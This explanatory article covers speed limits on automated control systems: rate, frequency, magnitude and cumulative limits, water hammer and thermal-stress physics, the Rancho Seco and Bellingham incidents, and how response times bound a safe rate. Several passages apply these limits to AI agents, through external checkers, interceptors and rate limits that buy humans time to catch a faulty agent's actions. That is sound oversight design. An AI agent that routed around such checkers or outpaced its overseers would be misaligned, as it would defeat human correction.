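# Speed limits on automated control systems and AI agents

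## What a speed limit on an automated system is

A speed limit on an automated system restricts how fast the system may change something or how often it may act, but not what end state it may reach. Engineers put such limits on boilers, aircraft, nuclear reactors and trading systems. Developers now also put them on AI agents, which are AI systems that work on a task by taking a series of actions through software tools or machines.

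In a heating system, a speed limit can cap how fast the target water temperature rises. Suppose the water in a building's radiators is at 20 °C, and the program that runs the boiler calculates that it should be at 60 °C. Without a limit, the program would set its target to 60 °C at once and the burner would go to full power. With a limit of 2 °C per minute, the target rises gradually, reaching 22 °C after one minute, 24 °C after two, and 60 °C after twenty.

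Control engineers call the program the controller, which is the device or program that decides what an automated system does next. The boiler and its water are the process, the thing under control (a car or a database can also be a process). The target of 60 degrees is the setpoint. A motor that turns a valve is an actuator, the part that carries out a command. A sensor measures the water's temperature, the controller compares the reading with the setpoint and sends a command, the actuator moves, the water warms, and the sensor measures again. This is a feedback loop, and Caltech calls the loop of sensing, computation and actuation the central concept in control.

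The limit of 2 degrees a minute applies to the setpoint, or target temperature, rather than to the temperature of the water. With a weak boiler the water will lag behind the setpoint, and with a badly tuned one it may overshoot. Lake Shore, a maker of temperature controllers, warns its users that a setpoint ramp differs from a temperature ramp. In its example, a setpoint that climbs to 100 kelvin at 1 kelvin a minute takes 100 minutes to get there.

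### Four kinds of limit

The rule of 2 degrees a minute is a rate-of-change limit, a cap on how far an output may move per unit of time. Industrial heater controllers offer it as a menu setting. On the controller described in Watlow's *Series 988 User's Manual*, the operator can turn the limit, or ramp, off, apply it only at startup, or apply it at startup and at every setpoint change.

A cap on movement does little for equipment that is either on or off, with no positions in between. Engineers instead use an action-frequency limit, which caps how many separate actions a system may take in a given time. Many home thermostats have one. Mysa's *Understanding Heating or Cooling Delays* describes a thermostat that allows electric heating 12 starts an hour, gas or oil heating 6, and a heat pump 3. It enforces the heat pump limit by keeping starts at least 20 minutes apart. If a cycle begins at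 1:00 and ends at 1:10, and the room needs heat again at 1:16, the heat pump waits until 1:20. This is stricter than only limiting starts to three an hour, which would allow three in quick succession and then none for the rest of the hour.

A closely related limit is the minimum dwell time, the shortest time that must pass before the same equipment may switch again. Mysa's thermostat keeps a compressor off for 5 minutes after each run so that the pressures inside can equalise. In Trane's *Symbio Compressor Minimum Runtime*, a heat-pump compressor stays on for at least 5 minutes and off for at least 3, unless an immediate shutdown or a protection function overrides the timers. ASHRAE (2021), the American society of heating and cooling engineers, recommends longer times for a whole hot-water plant, which should stay off for at least 15 minutes before it starts and on for at least 15 before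 it stops. This allows at most one start every half hour.

The same ASHRAE guideline also sets a maximum setpoint for the water supply. This is a magnitude limit, which restricts how high or low an output may go, no matter how slowly it gets there. Rockwell Automation's *Using Output Limiting (PID)* describes an industrial version that keeps a controller's output between a lower and an upper percentage and raises an alarm when the output reaches either one.

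A cumulative limit caps total change, or the total number of actions, over a long period. For example, under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Component Cyclic or Transient Limits*, a page of operating rules for a reactor, the reactor's coolant system may go through 500 heatups from below 70 °F to above 541 °F, and 500 cooldowns over the same range. The rules also set a rate limit of under 100 °F an hour, so each heatup takes at least 4.7 hours. A plant that heated up once a month would take more than 41 years to reach 500 heatups. Software has similar but cruder limits. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of 35 developers of AI agent products, three described cutting an agent off when it ran past its expected time or budget, and one of the three did so after too many iterations.

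The building's heating could have one limit of each kind: a maximum setpoint change of 2 degrees a minute, a maximum of three burner starts an hour, a ceiling of 65 degrees, and a maximum of 500 warm-ups from cold over the boiler's life. These figures are only illustrative. With these limits in place, four different controller faults would have the following results.

| Fault | 2 degrees a minute | 3 starts an hour | Ceiling of 65 degrees | 500 warm-ups in all |
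|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setpoint jumps from 20 to 60 | Stretches the jump over 20 minutes | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Setpoint creeps up 1 degree a minute towards 100 | No effect | No effect | Stops it at 65 | No effect |
| Burner switches on and off every minute, setpoint steady at 60 | No effect | Holds it to 3 starts an hour | No effect | No effect |
| Full warm-up and cool-down every two hours, day and night | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops it after about six weeks |

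Each fault gets past three of the four limits. The creeping setpoint matters most for safety, because people are likely to expect too much of a speed limit in that case. A rate-of-change limit can slow the setpoint's move to a wrong value but can't prevent it. Even if a fault drove the setpoint straight from 60 to 100 and there were no ceiling, a limit of 2 degrees a minute would let it get there in 20 minutes, and the water would end up just as hot as after a jump.

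An action-frequency limit has a different gap, because it counts actions regardless of how large their effects are. A limit of three burner starts an hour allows three starts at full power as well as three at low power. Similarly, a limit of one action a minute allows a software agent to delete a database as well as read a file.

A magnitude limit can become impossible to keep before the system crosses it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit the wall, so it still satisfies the constraint, but no brakes can stop it in time. A limit on position is only useful together with some control over speed, which is one reason real systems tend to have several kinds of limit at once.

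### Where the limit can sit

The easiest place to put a speed limit is inside the decision-making program. ASHRAE (2019) includes such a limit in the logic that adjusts setpoints in large buildings. Equipment around the building sends requests to the program. At every time step, the program takes the number of requests, subtracts the number that the operator has chosen to ignore, multiplies the rest by a fixed increment, and moves the setpoint by the result, up to a fixed maximum. With an increment of 1 degree and a maximum of 3, twenty requests would move the setpoint by 3 degrees. Because the limit is part of the program, a bug or a careless new version can remove it.

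A separate checker between the program and the actuator can also enforce the limit. NI, which makes measurement and control software, sells a block for this purpose, and NI's *PID Output Rate Limiter VI* (2023) instructs users to place it immediately after the controller. The block takes in the controller's command, a maximum rate and the interval between updates, and passes on a command that has changed no more than the rate permits. (A later section covers the algorithm, which has some awkward effects inside a feedback loop.) OpenModelica's *Limit the increase or decrease rate of input* describes a similar block for building controls, with separate rates for rising and falling, so a designer could let a heating system cool faster than it warms.

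A limiter can be more or less separate from the controller it limits. NI's limiter and controller are two blocks in one application, so if the application crashes, both stop. Other designs separate the two further. In *AgentWall* (2026), a safety layer for AI agents that run on a user's own computer, the agent can only propose an action. An interceptor receives the proposal before anything runs, and a different component carries out what the rules permit. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) reviews several such systems, including Progent, which deterministically checks the tool's name and arguments in every tool call. These systems mainly check what an agent does, but a checker in that position can also count how often the agent acts.

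The limit can also be in the actuator itself. ESBE, a maker of heating valves, lists valve motors that take 60, 120 or 240 seconds for a quarter turn. If a program commands the slowest of these to open a valve fully, the valve will take four minutes, however quickly the program wants it open. Software can't override this limit, so an urgent closure takes four minutes too.

An actuator's maximum speed may also not be safe. EmbeddedRelated's *Slew Rate Limiters* gives the example of closing a door. The strength of your arm limits how fast you can close it, but even a much lower speed may damage the hinge, the frame and your hand. If a motor is faster than the pipework can withstand, someone has to choose a slower motor or add a speed limit upstream in the control system.

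### Why an outside limit holds when the controller is wrong

In the heating example, the 2-degree rule can run in a separate checker. If the checker's last output was 20 degrees and a minute has passed, it will now pass on 22 at most, whether the controller's command is 60, 600 or the product of a corrupted memory chip. The limit comes from the checker's own subtraction and does not depend on the controller's reasons for the command, so bad reasons cannot weaken it.

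Domestic hot water systems use the same idea. Under the Scottish Government's *Building Standards technical handbook 2017* (2017), a thermostat keeps the water in a sealed cylinder at around 60 °C, and the cylinder should also have at least two independent safety devices to keep the water from exceeding 100 °C. One acceptable pair is a thermal cut-out and a relief valve. If the thermostat fails, the cut-out stops the heating before the water is hot enough to open the relief valve, which normally opens at no more than 90 °C. The cut-out is an automatic pause, meaning that a measured condition triggers it without a human decision. It does not reset itself, so the heating stays off until someone resets it.

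Hobbs and colleagues state the principle in general form for run time assurance, a family of checkers that take in the state of the process and the controller's desired command, and output the command that the actuator will receive. The checker passes a safe command unaltered and changes or replaces an unsafe one. Once engineers have verified the checker, its guarantee holds for any controller, including a human or a neural network too complicated to verify. They also do not need to repeat the verification when the controller changes, which is especially useful for software that changes every few weeks.

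A faulty controller can be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Without needing information about the pilot's condition, an automatic system on the aircraft detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

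*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) applies the same structure to an aircraft with a neural network in the pilot's role. The checker is a filter, designed to be completely independent of the network, that searches for the safe command closest to the network's output.

The guarantee holds only if every command goes through the checker. Mysa's thermostat ignores its hourly cap on starts when somebody adjusts it by hand, which is convenient for a technician and harmless as long as only people can adjust it that way. The checker also needs an accurate picture of the process. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid once the real system differs enough from the model, and they do not present run time assurance as a substitute for having some confidence in the controller. The guarantee also covers only the quantity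 the checker checks, as the table above shows.

### Two purposes, and why AI raises the question again

Engineers limit speed for two different reasons. The first is to protect equipment that rapid change would damage, and a limit does this without anyone monitoring the system. NI's *Control Output Rate Limiting* (2026) lists actuator wear and sudden demands for power among the effects of abrupt commands, and Watlow recommends its ramp for parts that would crack or warp if heated too quickly.

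The other reason is to leave time for correction. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents and defences against them, recommends rate limits and quotas partly because they allow more time for detection. Slowing the process helps in this way only if a person or a monitor detects the fault and can act before the process has used up its safety margin, the distance between the normal value of a quantity and the value at which harm begins. The response time is the time from the start of the fault until a correction begins to take effect. The next section explains how engineers get from these quantities to a number such as 2 degrees a minute.

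When AI takes the controller's place, both its actions and their pace become harder to predict. The people who tune a boiler controller know that it can only open or close a valve, but an AI agent works out its actions as it goes and may choose one that nobody considered when setting the limits. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that manage computer networks, says the main worry has shifted from a wrong answer to the "wrong change at the wrong time". It recommends that the agent propose changes, such as a restart or a shift of traffic, while the surrounding system controls whether and when they happen.

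If an agent makes one tool call a second and a person takes thirty seconds to read an alert about it, the agent will have made thirty more calls before the person finishes reading. Some of those calls may build on the mistake that set off the alert.

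## Why fast changes are dangerous and how a limit is calculated

A speed limit has two purposes, and each requires a different calculation. One is to prevent damage caused by speed itself, such as a pipe bursting because a valve closed too quickly. That limit depends on the physics of the equipment. The other purpose is to leave enough time for someone to correct a wrong change, so the limit depends on how long the correction takes.

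### Water hammer

When a valve shuts, only the water right next to it stops at once. The water behind squeezes up against it and stops in turn, so a front of halted, compressed water travels back up the pipe. Engineers call the resulting pressure surge water hammer. If the water was moving at 1 metre a second and the front travels at 1,200 metres a second, the front halts 1,200 cubic metres of water every second for each square metre of the pipe's cross-section. That water has a mass of 1.2 million kilograms, and stopping that much every second takes a force of 1.2 million newtons on each square metre. This is a pressure of 1.2 megapascals (MPa), about twelve times atmospheric pressure, on top of the pressure already in the pipe.

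Kodura (2016), in *An Analysis of the Impact of Valve Closure Time*, gives the general formula, which Joukowsky found in 1898:

pressure rise = density × wave speed × change in velocity

A student handout from Florida International University has a similar example. Water moving at 0.99 metres a second in a rigid pipe, if stopped suddenly, produces a surge equal to the pressure under a column of water 143 metres tall.

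The length of the pipe does not appear in the formula, but it determines how long the surge lasts. If the pipe is 600 metres long and starts at a large tank, the front reaches the tank after half a second and reflects as a wave of lower pressure. This relief gets back to the valve one second after the closure began. Now suppose the valve reduces the flow evenly over 10 seconds. By the time the first relief arrives, the flow has lost only a tenth of its speed, so the pressure has risen by only a tenth as much, or 0.12 MPa. From then on, the returning waves keep the pressure from climbing further. Kodura gives this result as Michaud's formula:

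pressure rise = 2 × density × velocity × pipe length ÷ closure time

Closing the valve only a little more slowly does not reduce the surge at the valve. In this pipe, closures of 0.1 and 0.9 seconds both finish before any relief arrives, so both produce the full surge of 1.2 MPa. *A parametric study of the pipeline hammer phenomenon* (2025) shows the effect in simulations of slurry, with closures that took up to 1.5 times as long as a wave needs to travel the length of the pipe once. The peak pressure at the valve hardly changed. Halfway along the pipe, where relief arrives sooner after the front has passed, the peak began to fall once the closure took longer than the wave's one-way travel time.

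The 0.12 MPa figure is also optimistic for a real valve. Michaud's formula assumes that the flow falls evenly, but a motor turning at a constant speed moves the valve evenly instead. An open valve adds little resistance in a long pipe, so the first part of its travel barely slows the water, and most of the slowing happens near the end. Kodura tested this with a butterfly valve, closed as evenly as possible, on a 177-metre steel pipe and a 240-metre plastic one, with at least 35 measurements on each. The surges were well above Michaud's values on both pipes, and Kodura advises against using the formula at all. Slower closing made a significant difference only when it took about ten times as long as the wave's return trip. The 10-second closure in the example only just meets that condition.

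*Surge Phenomenon during Slow Valve Closures in Short Pipelines* (2020) reports simulations of how long different types of valve must take to close for the surge to fall to half its sudden-stop value. The closure time was 14 units for one type, 22 and 70 for two others, and 150 for a quick-opening valve. If the unit is the wave's return time, as it is in Kodura's paper, the valve on the 600-metre pipe would need between 14 seconds and two and a half minutes to close, depending on its type, just to bring the surge down to 0.6 MPa. Limiting how fast the valve turns is therefore a poor way to limit how fast the water slows.

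In a long enough pipe, even a valve closure that takes a minute can be fast. In June 1999, a gasoline pipeline burst in Bellingham, Washington, after a valve about 23 miles downstream closed automatically. According to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation*, a letter from the US transport accident investigators, the valve took about 60 seconds to close once the pressure inside a terminal reached 700 pounds per square inch. At 1,200 metres a second, a pressure wave takes about a minute to travel 23 miles and back, so the closure was nearly sudden for a pipe that long. The pipe released about 237,000 gallons of gasoline, which caught fire and killed three people.

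The closure was only one of several causes, and the NTSB listed construction damage to the pipe first. Oil & Gas Journal's *Investigations continue on Olympic pipeline gasoline spill* gives the pressure at the rupture as about 1,456 pounds per square inch, well under the line's rating of 2,000, so the actual safety margin was much smaller than the rating implied. The computer system used to run the pipeline had also stopped responding. The NTSB concluded that if it had been working, the person at the controls could probably have prevented the pressure increase.

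### Thermal stress

Heat does its damage more slowly. When hot water touches one side of a thick steel wall, that side warms first and expands, while the cooler metal behind it holds it back. Cooling reverses the forces and pulls on the surface next to the water, which tends to open cracks. If the water warms at a steady rate and no heat escapes from the far side, the temperature difference across the wall settles at

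rate × thickness² ÷ (2 × diffusivity)

where diffusivity measures how quickly heat spreads through the metal. For a steel wall 20 centimetres thick, with a diffusivity of 12 square millimetres a second, warming at 100°F an hour produces a difference of about 46°F. At 1,000°F an hour, it would be 460°F. A wall twice as thick has four times the difference at the same rate. This helps explain why DOE's *Heatup-Cooldown Rate Limits Summary*, from a US Department of Energy handbook, names large components such as flanges and the reactor vessel as the ones that set the limit.

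Many American reactors have limited changes in coolant temperature to about 100°F an hour. The operating rules for the Duane Arnold plant, in a version from NRC (1989), apply this limit to the average over one hour and require staff to log temperatures at least every 15 minutes. Because the limit is an average, a rise of 100°F in ten minutes followed by fifty minutes of no change would meet the rule as worded, but would stress the metal far more than a steady rise. An hourly cap on a heat pump's starts has the same gap, since it allows all the starts to happen close together.

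A single rate limit may also be too crude for steel, because steel is more brittle when cold. The NRC's rules for another plant allow heating at up to 30°F an hour below 200°F, 50°F an hour from there to 345°F, and 60°F an hour above that. Warming from 70°F to 541°F at those rates would take about ten and a half hours, more than twice as long as at a flat 100°F an hour.

These limits protect the metal against fatigue, the gradual cracking that comes from repeated stress. DOE says they are meant to make the plant's fatigue life at least as long as its operating life. According to DOE's *Exceeding Heatup and Cooldown Rates*, going over the limit once is usually not an immediate hazard and calls only for an assessment of how much life the plant has lost.

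*Steam Turbine Rotor Transient Thermo Structural Analysis and Lifetime Prediction*, a 2024 engineering paper, reports that the turbine industry did not properly understand the link between quick starts and fatigue before the mid-1960s, and that cracked rotors were common. Large manufacturers responded by issuing guidelines on ramp rates, and electronic controllers later set the rate using their own fatigue calculations. According to Power Magazine, engineers first decide how many cycles of each kind the rotor must survive, then calculate how fast it may heat in each. Cold starts are rare, so they can be relatively fast, while everyday changes in load have to be gentler. The permitted speed therefore depends on the cumulative limit, so an operator who starts the turbine more often than planned has in effect been starting it too fast.

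### A reactor that cooled faster than its crew could react

On 26 December 1985, the Rancho Seco reactor in California exceeded its cooling limit after its control system lost power. The system's signals ran from −10 volts for a closed valve to +10 volts for a fully open one, according to NRC's training manual *Rancho Seco Loss of ICS Power* (2008). Without power, the signal was zero, so the valves went half open, releasing steam and letting in too much feedwater. The reactor had shut down automatically, but its coolant temperature fell 100°F in the next 7 minutes, as much as the rules allowed in an hour. The total drop was 180°F in 24 minutes, according to NRC's *IE Information Notice No. 86-04* (1986). The limit was a rule for the people running the plant and did not slow the valves.

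The operators realised within about two minutes of the shutdown that the control system had lost power. They overlooked a panel from which they could have closed the valves remotely, and sent colleagues to close them by hand. Closing the steam valves took nine minutes. One operator closed a feedwater valve but thought it was still partly open, and broke its mechanism with a wrench, which caused the valve to reopen. Water then overfilled a steam generator and spilled into the main steam line for about seven minutes. The Los Angeles Times' *Operators Not Ready* reported that four workers meanwhile checked the dead control panel without noticing that its switches had tripped. Power came back after 26 minutes, when a senior operator turned the switches on again.

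The plant had a similar event in 1978, when an operator dropped a light bulb into an open push-button and the short circuit fed false signals to the control system. NRC's *Rancho Seco Cooldown Incident of 3/20/78* puts the resulting temperature drop at about 305°F in one hour. According to NRC's *Loss of integrated control system power and overcooling transient at Rancho Seco*, investigators of the 1985 event found that the owner and the regulator had largely known about the weaknesses.

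If the plant could safely have lost 100°F in one go, the coolant would have had to cool no faster than about 3.8°F a minute to give the crew their 26 minutes. It cooled at about 14°F a minute in the first seven minutes.

### The bound for a direct drift

That division is the simplest way to calculate a limit. Let r be the fastest permitted rate of change, T the response time and M the safety margin. A fault can push the output the wrong way at no more than r, and the correction takes effect after T, so the output drifts by at most rT. To keep this within the margin,

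r ≤ M/T

In an invented example, goods in a refrigerated warehouse begin to spoil when the temperature setpoint is 8°F too high. Someone takes 15 minutes to notice a wrong setpoint, 10 to find the cause and 5 to enter a correction, and the refrigeration takes another 10 to respond. The total response time is 40 minutes, so the limit is 8°F divided by 40 minutes, or 0.2°F a minute. A program that adjusts the setpoint every five minutes may change it by up to 1°F each time.

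With steps there is no slack at all. Eight wrong steps, at minutes 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 35, use up the whole margin. If the correction arrives just after minute 40, a ninth step gets through and the setpoint is 9°F too high. A careful designer would choose a smaller step. (The same reasoning gives a bound on the number of separate actions, which a later section works out for AI agents.)

The two inputs are more likely to be wrong than the division. T has to be the longest plausible response time, such as at night when the person on duty is not the right one to handle the problem. A later section looks at how long people actually take. M has to be measured from the worst value that the process reaches in normal use. If the setpoint is sometimes legitimately 3°F above its usual value, only 5°F of the margin remains, and the limit falls to 0.125°F a minute. The value at which harm begins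 may also be lower than the one on the drawings, as it was at Bellingham.

### When the output fills a tank

The bound M/T assumes that the limited output is itself the harmful quantity, but often the harm comes from a total that the output adds to over time. For example, a valve controls the flow into a tank, but even a small excess flow will eventually accumulate enough water to make the tank overflow.

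Suppose the inflow and outflow balance until a fault starts to raise the inflow at the maximum rate r. After a time t, the inflow is too high by rt. It has been too high by half that on average, so the tank has gained rt²/2. When the correction begins at time T, the tank holds rT²/2 more than normal, and the inflow is still too high by rT. If the correction has to obey the same rate limit, the inflow needs another T to get back into balance, and another rT²/2 runs in meanwhile. The total excursion is rT², so

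r ≤ M/T²

If a tank has room for 2,000 extra litres and a response time of 10 minutes, the limit is 2,000 divided by 100 (the square of the response time), so the inflow may change by 20 litres a minute, every minute. If a fault raises the inflow at that rate, the tank gains 1,000 extra litres in 10 minutes, which is half the spare room.

| Minutes since the fault began | Excess inflow (litres a minute) | Extra water in the tank (litres) |
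|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 250 |
| 10 (correction begins) | 200 | 1,000 |
| 15 | 100 | 1,750 |
| 20 | 0 | 2,000 |

At minute 10 the operator is doing the right thing and the tank has used only half of its margin. The other half will still fill, because the inflow cannot come down any faster. If the operator starts two minutes later, the total is 20 × 144, or 2,880 litres, and the tank overflows.

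Response time matters much more here than it did in the warehouse because the allowed rate is inversely proportional to the square of T. Halving T from 10 minutes to 5 raises the allowed rate from 20 to 80 litres a minute every minute, while doubling T to 20 minutes cuts it to 5.

A faster correction also helps, though less. If the correction may move k times as fast as the original change, the total excursion is rT²/2 × (1 + 1/k). Even an instant correction only halves the excursion, because the water that came in before the correction began is still in the tank. A limiter with separate rates for rising and falling values, like the OpenModelica block in the previous section, could let the inflow fall faster than it rises. But a tank can also run dry, and a fault that lowers the inflow would then empty it sooner.

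Each further stage of accumulation adds another power of T. The angle of a car's front wheels accumulates into a change of heading, and the change of heading accumulates into sideways movement across the road. If a fault turns the wheels at the maximum permitted rate, the sideways error at first grows with the cube of the time.

### Process safety time

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems call the time available the process safety time. It runs from a failure in the process or its controls to the hazardous event that would follow if the safety function did not act. This definition comes from *Process Safety Time*, by the industrial equipment users' association EEMUA, and follows IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. *Configuring the safety program*, a manual for industrial safety controllers, requires the maximum response time to be shorter than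 the process safety time.

For a steady drift, the process safety time is M/r, the time the drift takes to use up the margin. Requiring T to be less than M/r is the same as requiring r to be less than M/T. In many plants physics fixes r, so the only way to satisfy the inequality is to respond sooner or find more margin. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Special Nuclear Inspection* describes an example at the River Bend reactor in Louisiana, where a short circuit stopped the cooling of a shut-down reactor. The water was warming by about 1°F a minute, so each degree of margin gave the crew about one minute. After three minutes, they sent a worker to reopen a valve by hand. With a rate-of-change limit on a controller's output, the designer can instead choose r to suit the people and equipment available.

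The comparison gives the wrong answer for the tank if the response is counted as over when the correction begins. With no correction, the tank would overflow when 20t²/2 reaches 2,000, after about 14 minutes. A correction that begins at minute 12 is within this process safety time, yet the tank still overflows, as shown above. If the correction has to obey the same rate limit, it must begin within about 71% of the process safety time (1 divided by the square root of 2). Alternatively, the response can be counted as over only when the inflow is back in balance.

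The time available also depends on when counting starts. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022), a briefing note on automatic safety functions, counts from when a measurement reaches the trip point, the value that triggers the function, because the time of the original failure may be impossible to determine. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) keeps the longer definition but splits the time into the part before the trip point and the part after it. If the tank's trip point is 500 extra litres, the tank reaches it about 7 minutes after the fault and overflows about 7 minutes later. An engineer who allowed the shutdown equipment the full 14 minutes would be giving it twice the time it has.

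Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* reports that people revising guidance in the field also found the definition of process safety time only partly helpful for deciding how fast equipment must respond, so they proposed a separate term, maximum equipment response time. Car makers call a similar quantity the fault tolerant time interval, according to Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time*.

A common rule of thumb is that the response should take less than half of the process safety time. Dearden calls the rule somewhat arbitrary, but explains that the spare half allows for equipment slowing with age, as valves start to stick and deposits build up on sensors. It covers a response time that grows by about 7% a year for ten years. Dearden finds that growth disconcertingly high for most equipment, and suggests 2% a year for clean valves and sensors and 0.5% for parts that should hardly slow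 at all.

The same ageing reduces the safety margin of a rate limit based on T. If the response time grows by 2% a year, compounded, it rises from 10 minutes to 12.2 minutes in ten years. A direct drift then goes 22% further than planned. In the tank, the excursion grows by 49%, to nearly 3,000 litres, even though the rate limit hasn't changed. The allowance of half is enough for a direct drift if the response time doubles, but in a tank with a rate-limited correction, doubling the response time quadruples the excursion.

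### Errors that stay within the limit

Both bounds hold only if somebody or something notices the fault. Otherwise, T has no upper limit, and no rate above zero is slow enough. At its permitted 0.2°F a minute, the warehouse setpoint would drift 96°F too high over an eight-hour night, and even at half that rate it would end up 48°F too high.

A slower drift can take longer to discover. Suppose nobody watches the warehouse setpoint, and staff depend on an alarm that sounds when it is 5°F too high. The remaining steps still take 25 minutes. At 0.2°F a minute, the alarm sounds after 25 minutes and the correction takes effect after 50, when the setpoint is 10°F too high. The limit of 0.2°F a minute was based on someone noticing within 15 minutes at any speed. With the alarm, the setpoint always drifts 5°F before anyone notices, which leaves 3°F of the 8°F margin for the next 25 minutes. The limit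 becomes 3 divided by 25, or 0.12°F a minute. An alarm set at 8°F would leave no margin, so no rate would be slow enough.

A magnitude limit closes this gap even if nobody notices the drift. A separate checker that rejects any setpoint more than 6°F above normal would stop the drift at that point, whether it took half an hour or a week. For the tank, the limit has to apply to the water level, because a cap on the inflow alone would still let a small, steady excess fill the tank.

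Neither kind of limit restricts how many times a change is repeated, so metal that weakens with repeated heating also needs a limit on the total number of heatups, such as the cap of 500 in the NRC rules.

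## How long people take to notice and correct a fault

The response time in these formulas includes the time someone takes to notice the fault, understand it, choose a correction and carry it out, plus the time the process takes to react. In the warehouse example, the total was 40 minutes. The human stages can together take less than a second or more than half an hour, so a figure from one setting is a poor guide to another.

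### Reacting and braking

People respond fastest in laboratory tests that require little more than noticing a signal and acting on it. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, asked 1,469 adults in New Zealand to press a mouse button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. They took 231 milliseconds on average, including about 18 milliseconds of delay from the monitor and mouse. The researchers also used a tapping test to measure how long each person needed to start a finger movement. Subtracting that left about 131 milliseconds for detecting the target.

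Few real faults are as easy to respond to as these bull's-eyes, which appeared every one to two seconds. The participants had practised and had only one response to make. The average also excluded responses slower than one second. Having to choose roughly doubles the time. In *Age-related slowing of response selection and production*, people had to tell a target from distractors, some of which shared its colour or shape. The youngest group took 476 milliseconds and the oldest took 595.

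Drivers need time to move a foot to the brake, but surprise affects the delay more. In a 2000 review of braking studies, Marc Green estimates that drivers take about 0.7 seconds to brake when they know exactly when they will have to, 1.25 seconds when the car in front shows its brake lights, and 1.5 seconds when something suddenly moves into their path. A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 45 metres in 1.5 seconds, before the brakes start to slow it.

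### Taking over from an automated car

A driver who has handed control to the car has to look up, work out what is happening and get hands and feet back into position. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured from the warning, or from the event itself, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds. (Aircraft certification uses a three-second assumption for pilots, which a later section covers.)

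Drivers' average times across the 520 experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Individual drivers varied more than this, because each figure is an average over a group. The variation also grew with the average, so conditions that slowed the typical driver tended to produce some very slow drivers.

Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds to the time drivers took to take over, in studies that compared drivers with and without one. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they had to take over. Most of the studies tested each driver more than once, so the overall average may be too low for a real emergency, which may be the driver's first takeover.

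People also take longer to respond when they have more time. The average response time was 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. In an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, drivers took an average of 1.14 seconds when they had 3 seconds available and 3.04 seconds when they had 7. The extra 4 seconds therefore left them only about 2 more seconds to spare. A rate-of-change limit may have the same effect, since a fault that develops slowly looks less urgent. A designer who halves the rate shouldn't assume that the response time will stay the same.

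Drivers use some of that extra time well, checking their mirrors and adjusting their position, and several of the studies found that fast responses under pressure came with hazardous braking or steering. Earlier reviews judged that a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds and that 10 seconds is adequate. Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend any figure. They point out that crashes depend on the slowest responses, such as a sleeping driver's, and that the averages leave out drivers who never responded. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where drivers may see little reason to hurry.

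### Teams in a control room

A control-room fault can take much longer because the hard part is working out what has failed. *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions* (Beare, Crowe and colleagues, 1982) reports on ten simulated faults run with 24 teams of reactor staff. For most faults, the response time is the time from the first alarm to the team's first relevant action at the controls. The table gives the median response time for five of the faults and the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of teams would be expected to act.

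| Simulated fault | Median (seconds) | 95th percentile (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel element damage | 7 | 22 |
| Feedwater pump stops | 10 | 55 |
| Loss of shutdown cooling | 7 | 57 |
| Leak in a condenser tube | 75 | 322 |
| Loss of condenser vacuum | 185 | 387 |

Teams responded fastest to faults with an unmistakable alarm and an obvious first step. To deal with the leaking tube, they first had to work out which of four condensers it was in. The loss of vacuum at first appeared only as a gradual drop in the generator's output on a digital meter. All but one of the teams acted before any alarm sounded, so the long response time for this fault includes the time it took someone to notice the drop.

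People can act on a fault quickly and still not correct it in time. When the feedwater flow controller failed, the median team took its first action after 12 seconds, but eight teams did not get the water level under control before the reactor shut itself down.

The simulator probably made the teams look faster than they would be at work. Beare and colleagues note that people in a simulator expect something to happen at any minute. The teams also had four or five members, while two or three people usually run a reactor. If any member can start the response, a team of four has a 94% chance of including at least one person who is faster than the typical operator. The chance is 75% for two people and 50% for one.

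### Time allowances in nuclear design

These exercises were meant to test a draft American standard, later published as ANSI/ANS-58.8, for deciding which safety actions people may perform and which need automation. The designer takes the time from the start of an event until the plant exceeds a design limit, then subtracts the delay before the first alarm and the time the equipment and the process need to react. The remainder is the time available to the operators.

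The draft then set the minimum time that had to remain. The plant had to rely on automatic systems alone for the first 5, 10 or 20 minutes, with the longer periods for rarer and more severe events. The draft added at least 45 seconds for every switch or valve the operator had to work. After a fairly common fault, a correction with four such steps needed at least 8 minutes, made up of the initial 5 minutes and 3 minutes for the steps. If the correction was needed sooner, it had to be automatic.

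The measured times fit this scheme only loosely. The tube leak and the loss of vacuum were in the 5-minute class, but the 95th-percentile time for each was over 5 minutes. Fuel damage was in the 20-minute class, but 95% of teams would have acted on it within 22 seconds. Beare and colleagues concluded that the clarity of the information mattered more than the severity of the event. The main argument for the longer allowances is that a dangerous accident frightens people and disorganises their behaviour. Beare and colleagues could not test this, because nobody in a simulator is in danger.

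American regulators never turned the standard into a general requirement. In 1995, an advisory committee told the NRC not to use the latest edition at the time to settle the question, because that edition's technical basis was not available for review. According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, the agency closed the matter in 2000 without new rules, citing better training and emergency procedures. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), includes methods for calculating and validating the time an action needs.

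Response times can be difficult to validate. The owner of the Salem plant in New Jersey changed an emergency procedure with more than ten manual steps and assumed that operators would have 11.3 minutes to complete it. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) reports that there was too little evidence for this assumption in the worst case, in which a particular valve failed to close. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, so the crews had never been timed practising for it.

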